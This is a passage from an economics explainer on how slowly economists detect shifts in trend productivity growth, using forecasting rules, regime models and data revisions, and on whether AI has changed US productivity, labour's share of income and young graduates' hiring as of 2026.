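These numbers are optimistic in some ways. They hold only if economists know the old trend exactly and know when to start counting. Even then, economists would have only a 50 percent chance of detecting a 1.5-point shift after 28 quarters when the standard deviation is 4, because the average change is as likely to fall short of the threshold as to pass it. For an 80 percent chance, they would need about 57 quarters.

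Annual figures seem to give an answer sooner. Edge and colleagues noted that the standard deviation of these figures is about as large as the shifts in trend, roughly 1.5 points, so the same formula gives (2 × 1.5 ÷ 1.5)², or four years instead of seven.

Most of this gain is not real. Annual growth compares average productivity in one year with the average in the year before, so each figure blends seven quarterly changes. Blending alone would reduce a standard deviation of 4 to about 1.7. But neighbouring annual figures share some of the same quarterly changes, so four of them contain less information than the four independent figures the formula requires. Allowing for the overlap brings the answer back to nearly seven years.

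Some of the gain may be real, because quarterly errors often reverse. If statisticians overstate output in the spring, they overstate that quarter's growth and understate the next quarter's, so the errors cancel over the year. Recessions reduce the gain, because they produce weak figures for several quarters in a row. With noise of the postwar size, four years is therefore closer to the minimum delay than to the typical one.

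### Learning a little each year

Forecasters do not wait for a threshold and then change their minds all at once. They revise their estimates gradually, and Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule describes how they do it. The rule comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating something that moves and that nobody can observe exactly:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

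Here λ is the share of each year's surprise that the forecaster treats as lasting. Suppose the old estimate is 3 percent, productivity grows by 1 percent and λ is 0.115. The new estimate is 3 + 0.115 × (1 − 3), or 2.77 percent. If growth stays at 1 percent, the next estimate is 2.57 percent.

Each year the forecaster closes 11.5 percent of the remaining gap, so learning half of a shift takes about 5.7 years. A larger λ speeds this up but also makes the estimate respond more to noise. The last column of the table shows the typical error from noise when the trend has not changed, assuming that annual noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and is independent from year to year.

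| λ | Years to learn half of a shift | Years to learn nine-tenths | Typical error from noise alone, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 8.3 | 28 | 0.3 |
| 0.115 | 5.7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| 0.22 | 2.8 | 9 | 0.5 |

The best value of λ depends on how much the trend moves compared with the noise. A value of 0.115 is right if the trend's typical change in a year is about an eighth of the typical noise. Edge and colleagues took this value from a study of output growth by James Stock and Mark Watson, and chose the other two to reflect the large uncertainty. One estimate they cite has a 90 percent confidence interval that includes zero, the value at which the trend never changes.

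The rule's estimates closely track those of real forecasters. From 1995 to 2004 the average estimate in the Survey of Professional Forecasters rose by 1.0 points, and the rule's estimate rose by 1.3. The rule also reproduces the survey's dips in 1997 and 2002 and the upturns that followed. A λ of about 0.10 fits the survey best.

The rule's estimate matches the survey only when it uses the data available at the time. In January 1997 the published figures showed productivity growing by 0.2 percent in 1995 and 0.7 percent in 1996. By 2004 the figure for 1996 had been revised to 2.5 percent. With the revised data, the rule's estimate rises steadily through the late 1990s, unlike the survey's. Forecasters in 1997 missed the acceleration because their figures did not show it.

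In the 1970s the rule does somewhat better than officials did. It gives 1.9 percent in January 1975, after the first year of recession, while the Council of Economic Advisers did not lower its estimate to 2.1 percent until 1977.

John Williams, who co-wrote the rule and now heads the New York Federal Reserve, returned to it in a speech, *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026). He calls the delay in seeing a new trend the "recognition problem" and reports that the rule has kept tracking the survey in the two decades since he and his colleagues developed it. This is a stronger test than the original one, because they could not have adjusted the rule to fit forecasts that did not yet exist. But it shows only that forecasters are about as cautious as the rule, not that either is right.

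The rule assumes that the trend drifts by small steps every year, but the trend seems to have shifted rarely and by a lot, so the rule adjusts slowly to large shifts, when speed matters. It also treats the published data as accurate. Edge and colleagues point out that a forecaster who allowed for later revisions should react even less to each new figure. Adjusting for the business cycle hardly changed their results. Finally, the rule uses only past productivity growth.

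### Adding pay and consumption

Kahn and Rich, then both at the New York Federal Reserve, tried to speed up detection by using more information. In the standard theory of economic growth, technical progress sets the long-run growth of output, pay and consumption per hour worked, once pay and consumption are adjusted for inflation. A lasting change should therefore appear in all three series, while an error or accident may affect only one. Their model divides the movements of each series into parts:

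change in each series = common trend + effect of the business cycle + noise peculiar to that series

They added data on hours worked to help identify the business cycle. The trend can be in one of two regimes, with growth of about 2.9 percent a year in one and 1.3 percent in the other. The model estimates the probability of each regime in each quarter.

A simplified example shows why extra series help. Suppose an economist starts with a 10 percent probability that growth has switched to the slow regime, and productivity growth in the next quarter is zero. With noise of 4 points, that reading is only about 1.2 times as likely in the slow regime as in the fast one, so the probability rises to 12 percent. If combining several series cut the noise to 2 points, the same reading would be 2.3 times as likely in the slow regime, and the probability would rise to about 20 percent.

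With only productivity and hours, the model in 2002 still gave a probability of about one half that the economy was in the fast regime. Adding pay and consumption raised the probability to 97 percent.

To see how the model would have performed at the time, Kahn and Rich ran it on the data available each August from 1993. The probability of fast growth rose noticeably in 1998, and by 1999 it nearly matched their estimate made with hindsight. They conclude that the model would have detected the change within two years.

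This is a real improvement, but smaller than it sounds. The two years are counted from 1997, the model's date for the change, but most economists date it to 1995 or 1996. Professional forecasters raised their estimates sharply in February 2000, only six months after the model would have identified the change with confidence. Kahn and Rich also designed the model already knowing that productivity growth had slowed once and sped up once.

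Financial markets did not help identify new trends sooner. Kahn and Rich thought share prices might respond to a new trend before output does, but adding them made the estimated probabilities more erratic, even with hindsight. Long-term interest rates may be no better, since in simulations by Edge and colleagues they rise only gradually after productivity growth speeds up, because investors have to learn about the new trend from the same noisy figures as everyone else.

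### The alarm of 2005

In the third quarter of 2005 the model began to signal a return to slow growth. The main reason was that inflation-adjusted pay seemed to be growing slowly, rather than any change in productivity itself. The estimated probability of the slow regime rose for about a year, then fell below 5 percent after the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised pay growth upwards. In November 2006 Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm" and concluded that trend productivity growth was still close to 3 percent.

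The slowdown had probably begun already. Five years later, Kahn and Rich (2011) reported in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* that their model now dated the return of slow growth to 2004. A later account of the same model, the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning* (2025), puts it in 2005. *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* (Foerster, Matthes and Seitelman, 2020), like Kahn and Rich, dates it to 2004, but uses a different model and total factor productivity. John Fernald found a break in labour productivity at the start of 2003.

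According to the Cleveland Fed account, the model detected the 1997 and 2005 changes within about two years. That may be true if the slowdown began in 2005, since the model would have had until 2007 to detect it. If the slowdown began in 2003 or 2004, the model was giving a confident wrong answer two or three years later.

The alarm was therefore right, though partly for a bad reason, since revisions removed the weakness in the pay figures behind it. Withdrawing it was a sensible response to the new data, but a probability below 5 percent overstated the certainty, because the model made no allowance for further revisions.

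The financial crisis then made the slowdown harder to see. Productivity growth of around 1.5 percent after 2009 could have been the aftermath of a deep recession. From 2009, Federal Reserve policymakers repeatedly predicted that output growth would accelerate strongly, then cut their forecasts to about 2 percent during the following year. Even at the end of 2019, Foerster and his co-authors estimated in their San Francisco Fed letter only about a 75 percent probability that the economy was in a slow-growth regime.

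### Why the first figures are so unreliable

The pay revision of 2006 was not unusual. Jacobs and van Norden (2016), in *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?*, argue that early productivity figures are much less reliable than early figures for output or employment. Output and hours usually rise and fall together, so productivity growth, the difference between their growth rates, varies less than output growth does. An error of a given size is therefore larger relative to productivity growth. The errors in output and hours also move together less closely than output and hours do, so they often fail to cancel.

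Suppose statisticians first estimate that output grew by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, so productivity grew by 2 percent. They later revise output growth to 2.5 percent and hours growth to 1.3 percent, which lowers productivity growth to 1.2 percent. The estimate of output growth has fallen by a sixth, but the estimate of productivity growth has fallen by 40 percent. If they had revised both output and hours growth down by half a point, productivity growth would still be 2 percent.

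The Bureau of Labor Statistics measured the size of these errors in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), which followed the official figures for all 64 quarters from 2000 to 2015. The bureau publishes its first figure about 40 days after a quarter ends and revises it twice in the next few months. Later revisions become negligible only after about five years.

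Over those five years the typical figure was revised up or down by 1.6 percentage points, when average growth was only about 2 percent. The first figures accounted for 46 percent of the variation in the figures five years later, and the figures after the two early revisions accounted for 60 percent. The early revisions did not help predict the size or direction of the later ones.

Revisions to productivity growth came mostly from output. Early output figures rely partly on projections, which statisticians replace when better surveys and tax records arrive, whereas hours come mostly from payroll surveys that are nearly complete by the time the first productivity figure appears. Over five years, revisions to output growth had a standard deviation of 2.1 points and revisions to hours growth 0.9 points. The correlation between them was only 0.17, so they did little to offset each other, and revisions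 to productivity growth had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Had the two been perfectly correlated, it would have been 1.2.

Random errors shrink when economists average many quarters, so the average error matters more for detecting a new trend than the size of the quarterly errors. In this period the errors did not cancel completely. Average productivity growth was 2.18 percent a year in the first figures and 1.86 percent in the figures available five years later. The difference of 0.32 points is about a fifth of the mid-2000s slowdown. In the mid-1990s the first figures were too low. Both times, the first figures made the change in trend look smaller than it did in later figures.

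Some revisions reflect a new definition of output. In 2013 the government began to count research and development as investment, as it had done with software in 1999. Together, the 2013 changes raised estimated productivity growth from 1995 to 2011 by an average of 0.15 percentage points a year, although the estimates for individual quarters moved by as much as 2.7 points in either direction. A new definition makes it harder to compare a forecaster's old estimate with a later one, because the two measure slightly different things.

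### What better statistics could and could not fix

*Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) tests whether data revisions are the main reason new trends are hard to recognise, in which case better statistics would solve the problem. Its model separates a trend from a business cycle and allows for errors in the data. The model uses five successive versions of each year's figure, from the first release to the latest.

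The model gives little weight to the first figures. Just over half of the weight in its estimate of the labour productivity trend goes to revisions made at or after the first benchmark revision, a major overhaul of the statistics that can come several years after the first figures.

Yet better data removed less uncertainty than the passage of time did. If the uncertainty about next year's trend in labour productivity, measured as a variance, starts at 100, all the figures and revisions for that year reduce it only to 67. Another 12 years of data on productivity growth reduce it to 26. For total factor productivity, the numbers are 78 and 36. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so after those 12 years the error for labour productivity is still about half its original size.

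Even when the first productivity figures are accurate, only later data can show which changes lasted. Goto and colleagues found that their real-time estimates lagged a few years behind changes in trend and sometimes showed false changes around recessions. Their real-time estimates of total factor productivity fell around the recessions of 2001, 2008–09 and 2020, but the falls disappeared when they used the full record.

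The Congressional Budget Office's estimates show how long a reassessment can take. The office first estimated that total factor productivity, adjusted for the business cycle, grew 1.2 percent in 2010. It lowered the figure to 0.6 percent over the following years, then raised it to 3.0 percent in March 2021. The official figures for actual growth in 2010 stayed close to 3 percent throughout, but the office had changed its judgement of how much of that growth was a temporary rebound from the recession.

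### How much faster could detection be?

The most promising way to detect a new trend faster is to use many more indicators to identify the business cycle. If economists can rule out weak demand as the cause of weak growth, they need fewer years of data to conclude that the trend has fallen. *Tracking the slowdown in long-run GDP growth* (Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella, 2017) combined 28 series, including output, consumption, car sales, new claims for unemployment benefit and surveys of business confidence.

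They assumed that one shared factor, the business cycle, drives much of the movement in all the series, and that long-run growth in output and consumption can drift slowly. Surveys help because firms report whether business is better or worse than before, so the answers have no long-run trend. If firms report normal conditions while output grows by 1.5 percent instead of 3, long-run growth has probably slowed. Consumption helps too, because people tend to adjust their spending more to lasting changes in income than to temporary ones.

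Antolin-Diaz and colleagues reconstructed the data available on each date from January 2000 and re-estimated the model whenever new figures appeared. The estimate of long-run output growth fell from about 4 percent in early 2000 to about 2.5 percent just after the recession. By the summer of 2010, the model's estimates indicated that the slow recovery reflected a lasting decline in growth. Two standard statistical tests for a change in average growth, applied to the same real-time data, did not give significant results until mid-2012. Professional forecasters were slower still, and in mid-2015 they expected long-run growth of 2.5 percent, when the model's estimate was about 2.

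This gain of two years over the standard tests is substantial, and a forecaster who ignored the change in long-run growth would have been about one percentage point too optimistic on average from 2009 to 2015. But even this model, the fastest method, became conclusive only in July 2010, five or six years after the productivity slowdown that economists now date to 2004 or 2005. The decisive evidence was a data revision that month, when the government cut its estimate of consumption growth in the first year of the recovery from 2.5 to 1.6 percent. Without the consumption data, the model would have needed another year.

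The model also measured total output, which depends on hours worked as well as productivity. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues later separated the two and found that labour productivity explained almost all of the decline. They estimated that productivity's trend had fallen sharply from around 2005, but for this analysis they used revised data that nobody had in 2005.

Any method that reacts faster also reacts to more noise. Kahn and Rich found this when they compared their full model with a version that used only productivity and hours. The full model caught the acceleration of the 1990s sooner. It also gave a 72 percent probability of a return to fast growth in 1977, 82 percent in 1986 and 67 percent in 1992, although with hindsight the probabilities for those dates were 10 percent or less. The smaller model raised fewer false alarms, but it still gave no clear answer in 2002.

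The rarer changes in trend are, the larger the share of alarms that will be false. Economists usually recognise only three changes in American trend productivity growth since the war, or about one every 25 years. Suppose a method catches 80 percent of real changes and has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any other year. In a century with four changes, it would catch about three of them and raise about five false alarms, so only 40 percent of its alarms would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would raise that share to about 77 percent, but the method would need stronger evidence and so would detect each real change later.

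Economists can do better if they have an independent reason to expect a change, such as the spread of a powerful new technology. If the chance of a change in any year were one in five instead of one in 25, the same method's alarms would be right 80 percent of the time. But the reason has to be a good one. In 1984, businesses told the Federal Reserve they were optimistic about electronic equipment, but their optimism was about a decade too early.

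## Has AI changed US productivity growth or labour's share of income yet?

American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That matches the average rate since 1947. Labour's share of national income has fallen to its lowest level on record. Commentators have linked both figures to AI. So far the data are consistent with a small effect of AI on productivity, and they show that AI did not start the long fall in labour's share.

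### The latest productivity figures

Productivity growth looks stronger in the newest quarter than over the year as a whole. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6 percent for July to September, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. The government has since raised its estimate of GDP growth in those months from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, so the productivity figure will probably rise too.

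Recent first estimates have been unreliable. The table tracks five quarters through successive issues of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The late March figures come from FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026), a report in a flooring trade publication.

| Growth in output per hour, percent at an annual rate | First estimate | Second estimate | Later estimate |
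|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9 (January) | – | 5.2 (August) |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8 (early March) | 1.8 (late March) | 1.6 (August) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8 (May) | 0.3 (June) | 0.8 (August) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4 (August) | 1.4 (September) | 2.1 (November) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6 (November) | – | – |

The estimate of US productivity growth for the fourth quarter of 2025 fell by more than a third in under three weeks, because statisticians revised output growth down from 2.6 to 1.5 percent.

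When the 4.9 percent figure for third-quarter productivity growth came out in January, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* reported that productivity had jumped "as businesses invested heavily in artificial intelligence". Growth then averaged 1.2 percent over the next two quarters, although companies were still building data centres.

### Is this a take-off?

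Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who proposed the productivity J-curve, made the best-known case that AI is already raising US productivity growth. In February 2026 he estimated in the *Financial Times* that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. The government had just sharply reduced its count of the jobs created that year, while forecasters expected output to have grown strongly in the final quarter. Brynjolfsson took strong output growth with fewer new jobs as a sign that companies were beginning to benefit from their spending on AI.

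Within days, the first official estimate put GDP growth in that quarter at only 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown. Productivity grew 2.1 percent in 2025, or 2.5 percent measured from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025. The second figure is closer to Brynjolfsson's estimate, which was somewhat too high.

Others date the acceleration earlier. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculated that productivity grew by 2.7 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the autumn of 2025. AI may have helped to prolong this acceleration, but it cannot have started it, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a few weeks before 2023 began, and even in late 2024 Americans spent just 4.1 percent of their working hours using generative AI.

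The size of the acceleration also depends on which periods are compared. Productivity grew by 2.1 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the middle of 2026, 0.6 points faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. If quarterly growth varies as much as it did from 2000 to 2015, when its standard deviation was 2.9 points, the standard error of average growth over these 26 quarters is 2.9 ÷ √26, or about 0.6 points. The improvement is about one standard error, half of what is conventionally required for statistical significance, and the pandemic made growth in these years more volatile than usual.

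### What else could have raised output per hour?

Spending on data centres raises GDP as soon as building starts. Jason Furman of Harvard estimated that about 90 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 came from data centres and related investment, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. This figure measures spending, although people often quote it as a measure of productivity, and much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported servers, statisticians add $100 million of investment to GDP and subtract $70 million of imports, which leaves $30 million of American output. Builders and electricians work to produce that $30 million, so output per hour rises only if their hours are more productive than average.

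Once a data centre is running, it raises productivity by adding to capital per hour worked, as any other machine would, even if nobody has found a better way to work.

The San Francisco Federal Reserve publishes estimates that try to strip out such effects. In outline:

underlying growth = growth in output per hour − contribution of extra capital − contribution of better-qualified workers − change in how hard firms use what they have

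Nobody observes how hard firms use their machines, so the bank's economists infer it largely from the length of the working week. They assume that when a firm's staff work longer hours, its equipment is also running harder. In February 2026 the Economist reported that underlying productivity gains were close to zero once the effect of investment was excluded.

This is good evidence that American firms are not yet getting far more out of the same people and equipment, but weaker evidence against an effect of AI. Companies build data centres because of AI, so subtracting the contribution of capital also subtracts part of what AI has added. Early estimates of total factor productivity are also unreliable, as the Congressional Budget Office's changing estimates for 2010 showed.

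Heavier use of existing staff is a plausible explanation for the productivity growth. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-search site, argued after the first quarter of 2026 that employers were getting more out of their workforces instead of expanding them, and that productivity growth could stall once they ran out of slack. Hours worked rose by only 0.2 percent in the year to mid-2026, while output rose by 2.5 percent. Economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) gave slow growth of the labour force as a reason for strong productivity. That is only part of the explanation, because adding fewer workers would normally slow output growth too, so something else must have kept output growing.

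The current data rule out one cyclical explanation, that firms are raising average productivity by laying off their weakest workers in a slump. Layoffs are low, and unemployment was 4.18 percent in September, 0.27 percentage points lower than a year earlier, according to Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (September)*. A milder cyclical explanation is still possible, because output often grows faster than hours early in an upswing, and Berger describes the job market's recovery as small but real.

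Lower immigration may also have raised measured productivity by changing the mix of workers. If 1 percent of the workforce leaves, and those workers produce half as much per hour as the average, output falls by 0.5 percent and hours by 1 percent. Measured productivity then rises by about 0.5 percent, though no remaining worker has become more productive. The Economist mentions farming and construction as the industries most affected. The official productivity figure excludes farms, so the loss of farm workers cannot have raised it. The loss of construction workers could have, as could the decline in temporary work, but these changes raise growth only while the mix is changing.

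### How much could AI itself have added?

The Economist also estimated the direct effect of AI with a short calculation:

contribution to growth = increase in the share of working hours that involve AI × gain in efficiency during those hours

The share of work hours spent using AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent by mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 points. Studies in real workplaces report average productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent. Multiplying the increase by these gains gives roughly 0.24 to 0.48 points of productivity growth.

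The Economist thinks this estimate is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use. Some spend it checking or repairing poor output. But the calculation also omits gains from better tools in hours that already involved AI, and it barely counts the work of agents that run by themselves overnight, because they use almost none of anyone's hours. Use has also grown since mid-2025. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work, up from 31 percent a year earlier.

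An effect of half a point would be valuable but nearly impossible to detect in the national total. With quarterly noise of 2.9 points, it would take about 135 quarters, or 34 years, to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The lack of an obvious AI effect in the aggregate figures is therefore weak evidence against a modest one. It is stronger evidence against an effect of a point or two a year, which should soon become easy to detect if underlying growth stays near its long-run average.

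Surveys of companies give the sceptics their best evidence. Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and his co-authors surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and about nine in ten reported no measurable improvement in labour productivity. In *The AI Moment?* (2026), Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Federal Reserve, offered a reason. She described lenders who save time and money by using AI to review documents and check loan applications but have not changed the process itself. She compared this to replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and leaving the factory floor unchanged.

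### Output that the national accounts miss

Some economists think the official figures miss much of AI's effect. Brookings' *Counting AI* gives three reasons. Companies prepare data, adapt models and retrain staff, and this is the kind of uncounted investment behind the J-curve. Price indexes adjust poorly for quality, so if a software company adds an AI assistant to its product without charging more, measured real output hardly changes. People also use many AI tools for free, so the benefits don't show up in market transactions.

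As in the 1980s, missing output lowers measured growth only if the amount missing keeps growing. For half a point of growth to go unmeasured for one year, companies would have to increase their unrecorded investment by half a percent of business output, which is well over $100 billion in an economy of about $30 trillion. For the same to happen in a second year, they would have to add as much again. Increases of that size are conceivable, since Brookings cites an estimate that American companies were already making about $800 billion a year of such uncounted investments in 2003. But nobody has measured how much of this investment is in AI, so a hidden boom is possible, but there is no evidence here of its size.

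Brookings also lists costs that the accounts miss, including security weaknesses that AI systems create and losses to writers and artists whose work developers use without payment. These costs would make AI's true contribution smaller. Free tools may also make people better off at home without raising the output of any business. That benefit counts towards whether AI has improved lives, but it does not belong in a measure of business productivity.

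### Why did labour's share fall?

The government measures labour's share of income in two ways. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides pay and benefits in nonfarm businesses, including an estimate of what the self-employed earn for their work, by those businesses' output. The bureau (2026) put this share at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The other measure divides employees' pay and benefits by the whole economy's gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that this share fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 below half.

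Generative AI did not cause most of the long decline. The first measure stood at 63.9 percent at the start of 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026), and has since fallen by about 11 points. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts it mostly between 54 and 57 percent from 2010 onwards, so seven to ten of the 11 points had gone before ChatGPT existed. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Governor Barr made the same point in a November 2026 speech, dating the start of the fall to 2001.

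The recent drop needs its own explanation, and simple arithmetic helps to find one:

percentage change in labour's share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in productivity − growth in the price of output

Labour's share of income rises when hourly pay grows faster than the income each hour of work brings in. That income depends on productivity and prices, so if pay rises by 4 percent while productivity and prices each rise by 2 percent, the share does not change. The table makes this comparison using the bureau's figures for the whole business sector.

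| Percent | 2025 compared with 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 compared with a year before |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay and benefits | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Output per hour | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Price of output | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Implied change in labour's share | −0.1 | −3.2 |

Productivity grew at almost the same rate in both periods. Labour's share held steady in the first and fell by about 3 percent in the second, or a little under two percentage points, because prices rose much faster and pay rose more slowly. A sudden gain in output per worker, the usual way people imagine AI shifting income from workers to owners, cannot explain the difference.

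The second quarter of 2026 is an extreme case. In nonfarm businesses, pay grew at an annual rate of 2.7 percent, productivity at 1.4 percent and output prices at 7.0 percent. Over three months, those rates would lower labour's share from 53.7 percent to about 53 percent, which is almost all of the recorded fall. Consumer prices were rising at an annual rate of about 6 percent, so the price surge went well beyond technology. Corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion that quarter, compared with $74.4 billion the quarter before.

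It is unclear why pay did not keep up. In the year to September, private wages fell by 0.6 percent after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026). Phillips reports that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly over the past five years. Nicole Cervi, a Wells Fargo economist interviewed by Marketplace, thought the lack of movement between jobs was holding wages back, since people usually get their largest raises by switching. AI could also be holding pay down if it makes employers less willing to hire or workers more afraid to ask for raises. It could also have raised profits at the companies that supply chips and computing. National figures cannot separate these possibilities from an ordinary burst of inflation that caught wage-setters by surprise. If inflation is the main cause, labour's share should recover as pay catches up.

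### Warsh's bet on another 1990s

The Federal Reserve has to set interest rates before anyone settles these questions. In November 2025, shortly before his nomination as chairman, Kevin Warsh wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force". He has compared AI with the 1990s boom, when Alan Greenspan expected faster productivity growth and resisted raising rates.

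The comparison holds for labour cost per unit of output, which rose by only 1.4 percent in the year to mid-2026 and fell in the third quarter, much as it barely rose in 1998. The comparison is weaker for inflation. Greenspan's best clue was that inflation kept coming in lower than forecasters expected, whereas today it has been above the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target for almost six years. Businesses' prices have also risen more than three times as fast as their unit labour costs, so if AI is making production cheaper, customers have yet to benefit.

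For now, AI is pushing some prices up. The Bloomberg column *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026) describes how AI companies' demand for specialised memory chips uses up factory capacity that would otherwise make memory for personal devices. Prices of personal computers and related equipment have risen by 9.7 percent in a year. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, has likewise said that AI's effect on prices is clear while its effect on productivity is not.

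This is one of the few effects of AI that economists can attribute with some confidence, because the mechanism is known and prices have risen for the products it should affect. But it directly adds little to inflation. If computers make up half a percent of household spending, a 9.7 percent increase in their price adds about 0.05 percentage points. AI spending may also raise electricity and construction costs, which is harder to trace. New memory factories should open in 2027 and 2028, so Warsh could be right about the long run even if his critics are right about the present.

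The Federal Reserve's staff made a similar argument in 1999, when they warned that a productivity boom raises demand before it raises supply. Governor Cook's warning that unemployment could rise without slack is another reason not to cut rates quickly. So someone who accepts Warsh's view of productivity could still disagree with him about rates. The committee has not relied heavily on his view. It raised its interest rate by a quarter of a point in September 2026 and held it at 3.75 to 4 percent in October.

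Daly draws a more cautious lesson from the 1990s. She said in San Jose in February 2026 that most economy-wide studies find limited evidence of a significant effect from AI. She doubts that national statistics will give all the answers and wants policymakers to look at detailed data and talk to companies, as Greenspan did. She credits his success to good practice as well as luck. His earlier hunches, drawn from the same kind of conversation, did less well. Daly also mentions in her footnotes other things that helped in the 1990s, such as globalisation and stable food and energy prices, conditions that do not hold in 2026.

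Warsh has followed the advice to talk to companies. His task force on jobs and productivity, one of five reviewing how the Federal Reserve works, heard mixed testimony at the San Francisco Federal Reserve in November 2026. Brown (2026) reported on the hearing for Axios in *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI*. Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times more productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80 percent. These are the same claim, since work that takes a fifth of the time costs a fifth as much. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe said that twice as many new businesses were starting on its platform each week as a year before.

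If every employer matched Affirm, the effect should already be visible. If programmers account for 2 percent of the country's labour costs, cutting the cost of their work by 80 percent would save 1.6 percent of all labour costs, or 0.8 points of productivity growth a year over two years. Official growth since 2024 leaves little room for that on top of growth from other sources, and most executives in Yotzov's survey report no gain. Affirm is probably unusual, or its engineers' new features add less to sales than their number suggests.

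The investor Marc Andreessen, who co-leads the task force, expects both enthusiasts and pessimists to be disappointed. He divides the economy into industries that change quickly, such as technology and media, and those where he thinks regulation prevents rapid change, such as health care, education and housing. Simple arithmetic partly supports his view. If the fast industries make up a fifth of the economy and their productivity grows by an extra 5 percent a year, productivity across the economy grows by an extra 1 percent a year at first. As their products get cheaper, their share of spending may shrink, which would reduce their contribution to growth.

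Erik Wexler, who runs the large non-profit health system Providence, gave the hearing a counterexample from one of the slow industries. He said software that writes up appointments saves some of his doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. This will raise measured productivity if the doctors use the time to see more patients. If they go home earlier and their employer records the same hours as before, output per hour will not change, although the doctors are better off.

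Warsh has asked for recommendations by the end of 2026 but has warned that some of the task forces may be late. The fourth-quarter productivity figure will not be out until 2027, so the jobs and productivity group will have to write without it.

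## Is AI behind the weak hiring of young workers?

An effect too small to show in national totals can still be large for a small group, so many economists looking for AI's effect on jobs have studied people at the start of their careers. In June 2026 the unemployment rate was 5.7 percent for recent American graduates (people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree) and 4.1 percent for all workers, according to New York Federal Reserve figures in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). In a 2026 survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, 47 percent of new graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field.

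They may be right, but the unemployment figures are poor evidence for it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Employers have been hiring and dismissing fewer people than usual, which is hard on anyone who does not yet have a job. To isolate the effect of AI, economists have to compare young people in different occupations.

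### Four numbers and an assumption

The usual method starts by scoring each occupation for AI exposure. In the most widely used scores, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, a task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do that.

Economists then rank the occupations and split them into five groups. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), lists dancers and construction helpers as examples at the bottom. People who check compliance with banking laws are near the top because they mostly process standard text.

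The table compares employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of the subject. Employment in each group is set to 100 at the start.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the two most exposed fifths of occupations | 100 | 89 |
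| In the three least exposed fifths | 100 | 110 |

A difference-in-differences comparison uses the less exposed jobs to estimate what would have happened to the exposed jobs without AI. If employment in exposed jobs had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs, it would be 110. It is 89, which is 21 points, or 19 percent, lower (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81).

The 19 percent measures the effect of AI only if nothing else made employment in the two groups diverge after November 2022. It is also a poor measure of how many people are out of work. Suppose 100 young people would have taken exposed jobs and another 100 less exposed ones. If five of the first group take less exposed jobs instead, employment falls to 95 in exposed jobs and rises to 105 in the others, a gap of 10 points, although everyone has a job.

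A general slump in the occupations most exposed to AI is unlikely to explain the weak hiring of young workers. Such a slump should have hurt experienced staff too, but employment of people aged 35 to 49 in those occupations grew by about 10 percent. This does not rule out causes other than AI that mainly affect beginners.

### What the payroll records contain

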